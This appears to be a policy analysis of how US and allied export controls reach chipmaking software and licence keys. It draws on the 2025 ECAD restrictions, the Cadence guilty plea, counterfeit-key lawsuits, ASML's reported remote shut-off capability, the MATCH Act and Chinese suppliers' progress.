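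On 2 July, BIS told Synopsys that it had withdrawn the restrictions with immediate effect, and the company began restoring access to the affected products. Tony Hemmelgarn, who heads Siemens's software business, wrote in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) that by 3 July Siemens had "restored full access" to its software and technology and resumed sales and support in China. The restrictions ended while Washington and Beijing were easing a wider trade dispute.

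For about five weeks, Chinese customers could not make new purchases or get technical support, and they lost at least some access to the vendors' software. Neither Synopsys nor Siemens mentioned licence keys separately, but under the December 2024 rule a vendor could not lawfully issue or renew them without an export licence.

Neither company reported switching off programs that customers had already installed. The letters did not restrict the use of installed software, so a design team with a valid key on its own server could presumably keep working, though without bug fixes or help from the vendor's engineers. A team whose key expired in June would have been much worse off.

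Few keys are likely to have expired in that time. Synopsys's restrictions lasted 34 days. If its customers had one-year keys with expiry dates spread evenly over the year, about 9 percent (34 ÷ 365) would have expired during the cut-off. With three-year keys, the share would have been about 3 percent.

The episode is good evidence that BIS can stop deliveries quickly by writing to a few companies, without publishing a new rule, but poor evidence of what customers do once their software stops working, because a company that has lost access for a month can postpone some work and wait. A company expecting to lose access for years would have more reason to switch to a Chinese supplier or look for a counterfeit key.

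### Software without its key

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) investigation of Cadence provides evidence from a longer period. In its *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, which settled the case in July 2025, BIS found that Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron had continued to download Cadence's ECAD software after being added to the Entity List. Cadence had procedures for cutting off listed customers, but gaps in its systems left the downloads available.

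The downloads lasted from about eight months to nearly two years. Mikron's ran from October 2016 to August 2018 and Huawei's from May 2019 to April 2021. SMIC's began in April 2021, four months after BIS listed the company, and ended that December.

Cadence did not give the three companies the keys for most of this software, so they could not unlock it. Withholding keys therefore largely worked, even after Cadence had failed to prevent the downloads. BIS limited this finding to "the majority" of the downloads, which suggests that the companies could use some of the software. BIS did not publish how much they downloaded or how much of it they could run.

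BIS still treated the downloads as illegal exports and charged Cadence with three violations. Someone who has a locked program might later open it with a counterfeit key, so a vendor needs to block the download as well as withhold the key.

### Switching off a machine from a distance

ASML can reportedly disable its most advanced scanners with a command, which would take effect at once, without waiting for a key to expire.

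In May 2024, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources in reporting that ASML and the chipmaker TSMC could disable EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. The South China Morning Post ran the story as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, and the Bangkok Post ran it with more detail on the mechanism as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. The scanners need regular servicing and updates, and ASML could remotely force a shut-off as part of that work.

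ASML declined to comment when the technology news site TNW (2024) asked about the report. ASML says embedded software "steers and controls" all of its lithography systems, and TNW speculated that this software might contain a kill switch. Software that runs a machine can usually stop it, but the vendor also needs a way to send the command.

The Bloomberg report concerns only EUV scanners in Taiwan. TSMC has reason to cooperate there, because the shut-off would stop an invader from using its machines. A Chinese chipmaker would want to prevent ASML from disabling its immersion DUV scanners, and its simplest defence would be to keep them off the internet.

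Some Chinese customers already work offline. A technician who visited a military university for Cadence reported that the site had no email or internet access because it was "military related with very strict rules". A vendor could not send a shut-off command to such a site or receive usage data from it. A commercial chipmaker may be less strict, but it also has trade secrets to protect and could disconnect its tools if it feared a shut-off.

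A vendor could instead program a machine to stop unless somebody entered a new code every few months. This would work without an internet connection, but the vendor would have to add the timer before the factory became suspicious, because a suspicious factory could refuse the update containing it and keep the old version. Chipmakers in other countries might also worry that the US government could order the vendor to stop their machines.

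### The Cadence case

The main part of the Cadence case concerns a customer that BIS had already banned, the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission supervises. BIS added the university to the Entity List on 18 February 2015 for using American components in supercomputers that the agency linked to nuclear weapons work.

Cadence's Chinese subsidiary continued to supply the university under an alias, Central South CAD Center. Cadence's customer database listed the centre at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, an address that does not exist, but the university's campus has a 54 Deya Road.

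Cadence's export control officer emailed staff about the listing the day it was made, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* (2025). Three months later, the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to use the alias in English and write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".

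According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2025), the criminal charging document, the subsidiary made at least 56 illegal exports worth $45.3 million. The department's press release puts the number at 59 or more. Hardware, including equipment on loan, accounted for about $32 million, and reusable chip designs for almost $11 million. The 17 software sales were worth $2.6 million, or 6 percent of the total.

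The hardware was fairly visible because engineers had to install it at the site, which one technician described as a "military based campus". University staff could download the software and chip designs from Cadence's portals without a visit from engineers.

The university would also have needed keys to run most of this software, and the alias probably made them easy to obtain. A typical licence file identifies a server but not the organisation that owns it, so a key that Cadence issued to Central South CAD Center would have worked for the university.

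Other employees also noticed something odd about the customer. A credit manager wrote in April 2020 that "there is literally nothing about them in English" and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. The finance department was worried about late payment, not export controls, and Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of products to the customer.

Cadence's American lawyers found the connection in September 2020, when a change in the EAR led them to check customers more closely. By then the university had been on the Entity List for more than five and a half years. Cadence stopped selling to the alias but agreed to transfer the alias's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer, even though one employee described the two as "the same customer". Cadence transferred software and chip designs to Phytium until February 2021 and cut the company off at the end of March, about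 a week before BIS listed it.

BIS acted on the alias Central South CAD Center later than Cadence did. It sent Cadence a formal warning about the alias in November 2021, 14 months after Cadence dropped the customer, and added the name to the Entity List in June 2022. Prosecutors say the conspiracy ran from February 2015 to April 2021.

Cadence agreed to plead guilty in July 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) set a criminal fine of $72.5 million and a forfeiture of $45.3 million. BIS imposed a separate civil penalty of $95.3 million. Each agency credited some of what Cadence paid the other, so the company owed about $140.6 million in all. It also accepted three years' probation and two internal audits of its export compliance.

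Cadence's total penalty was roughly three times the value of the illegal exports. Suppose a company cared only about money and kept the full value of such sales as profit. A penalty of this size would deter it only if it thought the government had at least about a one-in-three chance of catching it (45.3 ÷ 140.6 = 0.32). Real profits are lower than sales, and companies also worry about their reputations, so a smaller chance may be enough. Employees can see the risk differently, since some of the subsidiary's staff earned commissions on these sales while Cadence paid the penalty.

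### Counterfeit keys

Customers can also run software with keys that the vendor never issued. ECAD vendors have brought a series of lawsuits over this in California. In several, they relied on evidence from a feature known as "call home" or "phone home", which can detect unauthorised use and report it to the vendor over the internet.

Synopsys used such data against the network equipment maker Ubiquiti in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc.*, a federal case that began in 2017. Synopsys alleged more than 39,000 uses of counterfeit keys. The two sides settled in January 2019 with an agreed judgment and a permanent injunction.

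A second federal court considered similar evidence in *Synopsys, Inc v. AzurEngine Technologies, Inc* (2019). Synopsys's software runs only after a user obtains a key from a licence server. The company's data suggested that people linked to AzurEngine had bypassed this check at least 15,000 times, and the court found at an early stage of the case that AzurEngine had probably bypassed it.

In *Synopsys, Inc. v. Sunlune Corporation* (2024), the defendant was a chip design company that paid for a licence to some Synopsys products and used counterfeit keys to go beyond it. Sunlune did so more than 11,000 times, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage (2024). The judge awarded Synopsys the legal maximum of $2,500 for each use, or $27.5 million. Sunlune never appeared through a lawyer, so the court did not hear a full defence.

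The largest number comes from *Cadence v. Yunjing* (2026), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Yunjing is a Chinese group that makes robot vacuum cleaners under the name Narwal. Cadence says its phone-home system recorded more than 200,000 unauthorised uses between January 2022 and July 2025, under at least 80 usernames linked to Narwal email addresses. That averages about 58 uses a month per username, or two to three each working day, which would fit routine use by a team.

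Yunjing's lawyer said that company policy forbids unlicensed software, but the group also named a third-party website as the source of any Cadence software on its computers. It argued that American law on bypassing copy protection does not apply to conduct in China. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* examines this issue. In March 2026 the judge let the case proceed, but Cadence still has to prove its allegations.

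Cadence's records also suggest that finding unauthorised use does not stop it. The company had been writing to Yunjing about its findings since at least 2024, but was still logging unauthorised use until July 2025, three months after Yunjing asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit.

These cases cannot show how common counterfeit keys are, because vendors sue only the users they find. Yunjing said people could install and use its copies of the software without an internet connection, but some of its computers must have been online, or Cadence would have received no data from them. A company that kept all its design servers offline might use counterfeit keys for years without appearing in a vendor's logs.

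None of the four defendants was a chip factory. The cases are most relevant to computational lithography software, which also runs on ordinary servers. Control and service software for a scanner works only with particular machines and has far fewer users, so the market for illegal copies is smaller.

### Why a key is harder to police than a crate

When an American supplier ships a replacement laser to a factory in Shanghai, it files a customs declaration, and officers in either country can open the crate and check the serial number. US exporters don't file customs declarations for electronic transmissions, so a supplier that emails a licence key may hold the only useful record of what it sent. BIS may never see that record unless it opens an investigation or somebody comes forward.

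Cadence creates its licence files in San Jose, California, and each file works only on one customer's server. A central list of these files could show who received each key, when it expires and which server it works on. BIS could quickly compare such a list with the Entity List, but it would miss a customer that appeared under an alias, as the military university did.

Keys are also harder to inspect than machines. BIS can ask to visit a factory and check that a machine is still there, although in China it needs the government's cooperation. To check a key, inspectors would have to examine the factory's servers and find out who was using the software. A company could reasonably object that this would expose its chip designs.

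BIS therefore depends heavily on vendors' compliance staff, on companies that report their own violations and on informants. Cadence did not voluntarily disclose its conduct to the Justice Department's national security prosecutors, who counted this against it. BIS's San Jose field office investigated the case with the FBI. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) invited the public to report suspected violations online or by telephone.

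Informants could be especially useful for software, since several kinds of employee may notice a problem, including salespeople, technicians and credit staff in the Cadence case. But someone who uses a counterfeit key inside a Chinese chipmaker is much less likely to meet anyone with a reason to report it to BIS.

BIS also has limited resources. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year to cover export licensing and enforcement for all dual-use goods. The Cadence penalties came to almost three-quarters of that amount. Investigations also take time. Nearly five years passed between Cadence's decision to drop the alias and the settlement.

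### Which keys are enforceable

How well a government can enforce a control on keys depends mainly on whether the key expires and whether the program has to contact the vendor's server.

| Type of key | Can the vendor end access? | Can the vendor detect misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term, with regular checks by the vendor's server | Yes, at the next check | Often, because the program must connect |
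| Fixed-term, with checks only on the customer's own computers | Yes, when the key expires | Mainly at renewal |
| Perpetual, with regular checks by the vendor's server | Yes, if the program stops when a check fails | Often, because the program must connect |
| Perpetual, with checks only on the customer's own computers | No, unless the customer needs a replacement key | Rarely |

The length of the term matters for keys that work offline. If expiry dates are spread evenly, a customer has on average half a term left when a cut-off begins, which is six months for one-year keys and 18 months for three-year keys. Vendors could issue keys with shorter terms to customers that BIS might later list, but those customers would probably notice and ask for longer terms.

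A fixed-term key also lets the vendor check who is using the software before each renewal. The vendor can ask whether the customer has changed its name or moved its servers. Cadence had many such opportunities with the military university, so these checks help only if staff follow up on what they find.

Regular contact with the vendor's server gives the most control, because a counterfeit key then has to pass a check on a computer that the vendor owns. The December 2024 rule does not require vendors to build in this check, and some Chinese factories would probably refuse it.

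Withholding keys is therefore more useful for restricting ECAD and computational lithography programs, which vendors can supply with keys that expire, than for restricting a scanner's control software. There is no public evidence that the scanners in China need a new key to keep running.

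## Whether the controls reach software from Dutch and Japanese toolmakers

The immersion scanners in Chinese factories come from ASML in the Netherlands and, in much smaller numbers, from Nikon in Japan. If ASML's engineers write a software correction at its headquarters in Veldhoven and send it from there to Shanghai, nothing leaves the United States, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require an export licence only if the correction is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for some other reason. In December 2024 BIS extended its control over foreign-made machines but did not do the same for foreign-made software.

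### Rules written for machines

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security created two foreign direct product rules. One applies to the most tightly controlled foreign-made tools when they are sent to anyone in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The other applies to a wider range of foreign-made tools for companies with a Footnote 5 designation on the Entity List. Both cover only "commodities", the EAR's term for physical goods.

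A foreign-made machine can fall under these rules if its maker used certain US software or technology to produce it, or if it contains a part, even a single chip, from a factory that relies on equipment derived from US technology. BIS found American tools so common in chip factories that it told exporters to presume any chip qualifies. Every modern scanner contains chips, so almost any scanner on the list could meet the test. The presumption can't bring software under US control, because software contains no chips.

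A plug-in key that speeds up a scanner is a physical object with a chip inside, so it could fall under the Footnote 5 rule if it matches an equipment entry, but the same code sent by email could not.

Even for equipment, exports from the Netherlands and Japan are largely exempt because BIS accepts that both governments can control these tools themselves. The exemption is weaker for spare parts already in China. ASML can need a US export licence to move a part classified under 3B993 from a Chinese warehouse to a Footnote 5 factory if that factory was not the intended customer when the part arrived.

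### How foreign software can still fall under the EAR

A US-origin program is subject to the EAR wherever it is stored. A Dutch program also becomes subject to them if a Chinese customer downloads it from a server in California. ASML could keep its Dutch programs from becoming subject to the EAR in this way by using a server in Europe.

Under the EAR's de minimis rule, a foreign program bound for China is also generally subject to US control if controlled US software makes up more than 25 percent of its value. BIS set the threshold at zero for some foreign chipmaking tools that contain US-origin chips, but those provisions do not cover programs.

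An older foreign direct product rule, which BIS calls the national security rule, does cover software. It applies to a foreign program only if BIS controls that type of program for national security reasons and the developers produced it directly with certain controlled US software or technology. A broader rule for Huawei and its listed affiliates covers items of any kind made abroad with particular US software or technology, some of which BIS controls only lightly.

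### A program written in California

ASML bought Brion, a Californian developer of computational lithography software, in 2007. Suppose engineers in California wrote the version that a Chinese factory uses to correct patterns on its DUV masks. The program falls under 3D993.c and is of US origin, so ASML must follow the EAR whether it sends the program from California or from Veldhoven.

ASML needs a US export licence to supply the program for preparing a scanner's masks to a factory with the Footnote 5 mark, or to an unmarked factory that it knows will use the program to make advanced-node chips. ASML can't rely on the exemption for Dutch equipment because BIS limited it to commodities. Under US law, ASML may therefore be able to ship a scanner from the Netherlands without a licence but still need one for the program.

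A renewal key needs the same authorisation as the program. This should hold even if ASML's Dutch staff generate the key, because under the EAR the requirement depends on the product the key unlocks. However, BIS's examples do not include a key made abroad.

### A program written in the Netherlands

Suppose Dutch engineers write a correction for a scanner's software, and ASML sends it to the same factory from a Dutch server. The correction is worth $1 million and contains $150,000 of controlled US code. The US share is 15 percent, so the correction stays outside the EAR on this test. If it contained $300,000 of such code, the share would be 30 percent, and ASML would have to treat the whole correction, including the Dutch part, as subject to US control.

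The 25 percent threshold applies to the program's value, not the scanner's. The program's value can be hard to calculate because vendors often include corrections in a service contract without pricing them separately. US code counts towards the threshold only if it would itself need a licence for export to China. Most Chinese buyers can receive 3D993 software without a licence, so it is unclear whether US code of that type would count.

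The national security rule might apply to a Dutch program for running one of the more precise scanners in 3B001, because 3D002 has a national security control. But it would apply only if the programmers used controlled American know-how or software to produce the program. An ordinary American programming tool would not normally be enough.

US control is weakest for the most common machine, the NXT:1980i. Its overlay puts it in 3B993, so its ordinary control software probably has no entry on the US control list and the national security rule would not apply. ASML probably needs no US permission to send a software correction unless the customer is Huawei or the correction contains a lot of controlled American code.

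### What Dutch and Japanese law require

The Netherlands has required export licences for ASML's more precise immersion scanners, starting with the NXT:2000i, since 1 September 2023. The Dutch controls also cover software specially designed for developing, producing or using the listed machines. Under EU law, sending software electronically to someone outside the EU is an export, so ASML may need a Dutch licence to send a new version of this software to a factory in China.

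On 7 September 2024 the Dutch government extended the licence requirement to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. BIS had already claimed control over these models in 2023 by setting the de minimis threshold at zero for such scanners when they were intended for making advanced-node chips. The rule exempted machines that were on the exporting country's own control list, so the Dutch listing returned the licensing decision for both models to the Netherlands.

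EU law gives governments less control over servicing than over shipments. It requires authorisation for technical assistance mainly when the work relates to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. An engineer who repairs a scanner in Shanghai with parts and programs already on site may not need a licence, but ASML may need one to send a replacement part or a new program.

In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would probably let some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China expire at the end of the year. ASML was still servicing scanners there in 2026.

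Japan has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since 23 July 2023. The controls do not name China, but shipments there need individual licences, while shipments to a group of friendly countries qualify for an easier procedure. Japanese export law treats programs as a form of technology, so a toolmaker may need permission to send a program designed for a listed machine. Japan has not publicly imposed a general ban on servicing tools in China.

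CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that both governments have also restricted support for advanced Chinese factories through steps that are "often discreet", so they may refuse more in practice than their public rules suggest. The Dutch list of 2023 went beyond the Wassenaar Arrangement, under an EU provision that lets member states add controls for reasons of public security. The paper therefore goes too far when it argues that neither country can control items outside the arrangement.

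### What the MATCH Act would change

Congress is considering a bill that could bring nearly all of this foreign software under US control. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the House version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 2 April 2026. It defines servicing to include calibration, diagnosis, training and "updating software or firmware", "whether in-person or remote", so a ban on servicing would still apply if ASML sent files instead of engineers.

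The House text applies to any item that "is or can be made subject to" the EAR. This includes foreign-made items with any controlled US content, so it would cover the Dutch correction with $150,000 of American code. It might also cover a correction with no American code, because it includes the direct product of any software or technology subject to the EAR. On a literal reading, the text could cover a correction just because the Dutch engineers used an American programming tool to produce it.

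Two overlapping restrictions would apply to tools already in China:

- At a "covered facility", all servicing of these items would need a US licence, and officials would have a policy of refusing it. This category includes Chinese factories that make advanced-node chips and any factory of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.
- For immersion DUV scanners and certain other equipment, the same policy would apply throughout China, even at factories that make only older chips. Existing factories that belong to foreign companies would be exempt.

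The text clearly applies to older machines at a covered facility. The countrywide restriction is less clear. If a country has not matched US controls, the restriction applies to equipment "exported from" that country. For the Netherlands, that phrase could cover every exported scanner, including those ASML delivered years ago, or only scanners that leave after the law takes effect.

The countrywide restriction also includes chipmaking software that already needs an export licence for "any destination in a country of concern". This wording fits 3D992 software, which needs a licence for every buyer in China, but is harder to apply to 3D993 software, where the requirement depends on the buyer.

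The House text does not mention keys. If BIS continued to apply its existing paragraph on keys, renewing a key would require the same permission as the machine or program it unlocks, so the bill would restrict renewals indirectly. BIS left keys that unlock dormant functions out of that paragraph, but the bill's definition of servicing might cover them, since it includes "any servicing" and "customization".

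The bill would also let officials restrict how toolmakers use American parts. The United States could bar ASML from putting a laser from its Californian subsidiary Cymer into any scanner for China, without claiming control over the Dutch scanner itself. This would give it strong leverage over new machines and replacement lasers, but it would not stop a software update written in the Netherlands.

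### The 150 days for allies

US officials would have to start negotiating as soon as the bill became law, and would have 60 days to list the equipment and factories it covered. After 150 days, they would have to either certify that every allied supplier country had adopted matching controls or name those that had not. BIS would then have to extend US control to exports and servicing by companies from the named countries.

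Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allies were taking "concrete, verifiable steps". They would need the agreement of the defence and energy secretaries. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadline would be 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension.

The bill's deadline for allies, even when extended to 240 days, is shorter than the time the Netherlands and Japan took in the last round. The Dutch controls on immersion scanners took effect 329 days after the first US chip rules of October 2022, and the Japanese controls after 289 days. The bill gives both countries a stronger reason to act quickly, because an ally that adopted all the controls could have the US restrictions on its companies lifted. BIS would have to reimpose those restrictions within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules. The law would expire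 after five years.

### Differences between the versions

The Senate version, S. 4281, has the same 150-day period and the same plan to extend US control if allies do not act. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* names the five Chinese chipmakers whose factories the bill would cover. The House text also covers facilities of Chinese toolmakers and of companies that have joint ventures or research agreements with a covered company. Its findings name 15 firms, including the toolmakers NAURA, AMEC and SMEE. The provision on joint ventures mistakenly refers to a paragraph that defines "export", so its scope will be uncertain unless Congress corrects the error.

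The two versions also started with different minimum lists for the countrywide ban. The Senate sponsors named immersion scanners and cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep holes in very cold wafers. The House text added cobalt deposition equipment and tools for making the vertical connections between stacked chips.

On 16 April the sponsors circulated a revised draft. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that they dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etch tools and softened the presumption that officials would refuse licences for servicing at covered facilities. Six days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text by 36 votes to 8, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

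The change on servicing survived into December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban. The effect on software would depend on BIS's discretion. BIS could allow a correction that prevents a scanner from damaging itself and refuse one that improves overlay. An administration that wanted ASML to stay in Chinese factories could approve most requests, while a stricter one could refuse nearly all without a new law.

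### Objections from allies and the sponsors' replies

Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma raised the Dutch complaint about sovereignty with US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick earlier in 2026, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Minister Sjoerdsma spreekt in Washington over exportrestricties ASML*. The European Commission supports the Dutch position. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them unilaterally.

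CSIS also writes that matching US controls would take extensive legislative work in both the Netherlands and Japan, and that the US cannot settle the matter with the EU alone because member states still run their own export controls. The US may struggle to negotiate because, according to CSIS, BIS has lost many experienced staff, restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings and reduced contact with foreign governments. These problems are serious because the bill relies on officials reaching detailed technical agreements within months.

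Another objection concerns memory chips, which demand from AI data centres has already made scarce. CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines, and CSIS warns that a sudden end to deliveries or servicing would reduce their output and raise prices elsewhere. The warning covers equipment and servicing in general, not just software updates.

The sponsors reply that the bill puts diplomacy first. Senator Andy Kim described it as a way to build a "unified, effective approach" with allies. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also supports working with partners before imposing controls on their companies. Allies could keep control of their own exports by adopting the restrictions themselves, much as the Netherlands did with the NXT:1980i in 2024. This does little to meet the Dutch objection, because the Netherlands would decide only who enforced the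 policy.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, argues that Beijing has exploited the gap between US and allied controls. This argument is stronger for Dutch-written software than for equipment, because the Netherlands already controls exports of the main scanners, while US rules hardly reach the programs that ASML writes in the Netherlands. The group also predicts that tighter rules and an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing scanners obsolete within a few years. Some other supporters expect a faster decline.

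### Where the bill stands

Neither the House nor the Senate version of the bill had reached a floor vote by 22 July 2026, according to TrendForce (2026). Its sponsors were by then trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In mid-July, a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026) said that the Senate's package of amendments would include the sponsors' bill. The House passed its own defence bill, H.R. 8800, that month (House Republican Conference, *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026).

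On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reported that the group included the MATCH Act, and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach it to the defense bill.

The outcome looked less certain five days later, when Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said the bill was too broad and might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against it. The compromise defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a draft without a bill number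 on 8 December, so the MATCH Act was not yet law. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

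## Whether a cut-off speeds Chinese replacement

A cut-off could weaken Chinese factories for a few years but strengthen Chinese suppliers for much longer. The closest test of this claim came in 2025, when BIS stopped deliveries of chip design software (ECAD) from the three main foreign vendors for about five weeks. Scanners have had no such test, since ASML has never left China. The argument about scanners is over what a Chinese company could learn from the machines if ASML left.

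### Design software after the 2025 restrictions

China's largest ECAD supplier, Empyrean, still has only about 1.5 percent of the world market, according to the financial news site 中财网's *华大九天三重驱动突破成长瓶颈 EDA国产替代加速* (2026). Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, put the combined share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens at over 85 percent. TrendForce estimates that Chinese suppliers met just over 10 percent of domestic demand in 2024.

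Empyrean's sales were almost flat in the quarter after the restrictions. They should have risen if the restrictions had sent it many customers.

| Period | Empyrean's revenue growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 21% |
| First half of 2025 | about 13% |
| Third quarter of 2025, just after the restrictions | 1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about 9% |
| First half of 2026 | 13% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 30% |

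A broker's note, *业绩低于预期，受订单节奏影响* (2025), attributed Empyrean's weak third quarter to the timing of orders and said that demand for Chinese replacements remained strong. Late orders should have appeared in the fourth quarter, but growth was modest then too. The Huatai analyst 谢, in *盈利暂时承压，EDA 全流程进展顺利*, had forecast growth of 28 percent for 2025, but the company's auditor, 大信会计师事务所, reported 8.4 percent.

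The jump in late 2026 looks more promising. 中财网's *华大九天收并购提速 EDA国产化核心受益* (2026) linked it to demand from AI chip designers and faster replacement of foreign software. But the jump is measured against the unusually weak quarter after the restrictions. Over two years, Empyrean's third-quarter revenue grew by about 15 percent a year, more slowly than in 2024.

Two smaller Chinese suppliers also grew in the first half of 2026, Primarius by 10 percent and Semitronix by 39 percent, as 证券时报's *EDA龙头业绩出炉* (2026) reported. Semitronix sells test equipment as well as software, so its figure is a weaker measure of ECAD growth.

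The foreign vendors had mixed results. Cadence told investors that design activity in China had returned to normal by the third quarter of 2025, when it also received some orders delayed from the second, according to StatementDog's *益華電腦 (CDNS) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Synopsys's Chinese revenue, however, fell 22 percent in the 2025 financial year, excluding its newly acquired subsidiary Ansys. Synopsys managers said that "the companies we cannot sell to are looking for alternatives", usually local ones.

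That remark is better evidence about long bans than about the five-week halt, because BIS had barred some of those companies years earlier. Also, most of the revenue Synopsys lost did not go to Empyrean. China provided 16 percent of Synopsys's roughly $6.1 billion in revenue in 2024, so a 22 percent fall is about $215 million, while Empyrean's revenue rose by only about $15 million in 2025. Some customers may have gone to Cadence or to smaller Chinese firms, and others may have spent less. The total also includes Synopsys's reusable chip designs, which had problems worldwide.

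Customers may need more time to switch. Chip designers use ECAD tools in sequence, and if they change one, they have to repeat every later step. Kundojjala and colleagues write that when two chip companies merge and settle on one vendor, the other vendor's contract runs down over two to three years, because teams can't change tools mid-project. A Chinese company that decided to leave Synopsys in June 2025 might therefore not finish until 2027 or 2028. The sales figures so far rule out a rapid shift to Empyrean, but a slow one is still possible.

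Gaps in the Chinese products also delay replacement. In October 2025 Empyrean still had no tool of its own for place and route, the step that positions a digital chip's components and draws the wires between them. It has since bought a stake in a company that makes such tools and plans to buy another company that specialises in optimising logic. Customers still need a key for foreign software for any essential step they can't do with Chinese tools.

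Investment has changed more visibly than sales, but the change began before the restrictions. *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起* (吴 and 胡, 2025) described a wave of mergers among Chinese ECAD firms, and DIGITIMES had already reported consolidation in August 2024. The state-owned China Electronics Corporation arranged to become Empyrean's largest shareholder that December, days after BIS put Empyrean on the Entity List. *China's domestic EDA market share doubled* (Liang and Lin) reported that increase in April 2024, more than a year before the halt.

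### Computational lithography and the XTAL case

Chinese suppliers have made less visible progress in computational lithography. In October 2025 Empyrean presented a program for correcting mask patterns, but it was for the circuits in flat-panel displays, which are far coarser than those in advanced chips. The broker expected Empyrean to extend it to memory and logic chips later.

Dongfang Jingyuan, a Beijing company, is closer to the needs of a chip factory. It sells manufacturing software and machines that measure and inspect wafers. In September 2026 it presented an AI system for finding lithography hotspots, the places where lines may merge or break, in advanced processes (网易's *东方晶源亮相IDAS 2026* (2026)). It is also trying to raise 2.5 billion yuan, about $370 million, through a Shanghai listing, according to Zhitong Finance's *Dongfang Jingyuan Science and Technology Innovation Board's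 IPO has been inquired* (2026). Neither the presentation nor the listing shows how many factories use the software for advanced masks.

Dongfang Jingyuan's history is also relevant to whether withholding software prevents China from obtaining it. Former employees of Brion, ASML's Californian software subsidiary, founded a rival, XTAL, in Silicon Valley in 2014. ASML sued XTAL in a California state court for stealing trade secrets, and a jury found for ASML in November 2018. XTAL went bankrupt, and in 2019 the court entered a judgment of $845 million. ASML also received most of XTAL's intellectual property.

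According to Bloomberg's later account of the trial, ASML's side said engineers had taken two million lines of source code and shared part of it with employees of XTAL and Dongfang Jingyuan. In its 2021 annual report, ASML described Dongfang Jingyuan as associated with XTAL and said the company was marketing products in China that might infringe ASML's rights. Dongfang Jingyuan said media reports on the matter did not match the facts.

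The theft took place years before BIS controlled computational lithography software for DUV masks, so no cut-off caused it. XTAL wanted to sell a competing product to one of ASML's South Korean customers, and ASML's chief executive at the time denied that the company was the victim of a Chinese national conspiracy. The case shows that ordinary commercial motives can be enough to lead to code theft. A cut-off could still raise the risk, because stolen code is worth more to a factory that can't buy the original.

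### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

Chinese companies have made much more progress with some machines than with others. Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, an analysis for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), give their shares of the world market in 2025:

| Type of tool | Chinese share |
|---|---|
| Polishing (chemical mechanical planarization) | 12.6% |
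| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% |
| Deposition | 9.8% |
| Lithography | 0.2% |

The largest gain in 2025 was in ion implanters, where the Chinese share rose by 2.8 percentage points. Deposition tools followed with 2.4 points.

China provided a third of ASML's business in 2025. If its share of all lithography spending was similar, Chinese companies' 0.2 percent world share would come to less than 1 percent of Chinese purchases. Bits&Chips puts local substitution in lithography at 18 percent, so its figure must measure something else, perhaps the number of machines or a wider group of equipment. Yole Group notes that Chinese lithography companies still concentrate on advanced packaging, which needs much less precision than printing the chip itself.

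China's immersion scanner programme is just starting production. A news report on Euronext gave a target of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 ASML shipped in 2025. Reuters identified the company behind them as Shanghai Aishengna and reported that its scanner needs more testing and remains far from matching ASML's. The scanner would still give Chinese factories an alternative if Western governments restricted servicing further.

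### What a Chinese company could learn from ASML's fleet

The lithography engineer @lithos_graphein fears that after a ban on servicing, Aishengna would take over ASML's scanners, study them part by part and read the machine data that the factories can't see. The data matter most to this argument, because ASML uses them to find weaknesses and improve the next version. With them, Aishengna would know how a large fleet behaves in daily production, and could develop a scanner good enough to make the export controls irrelevant.

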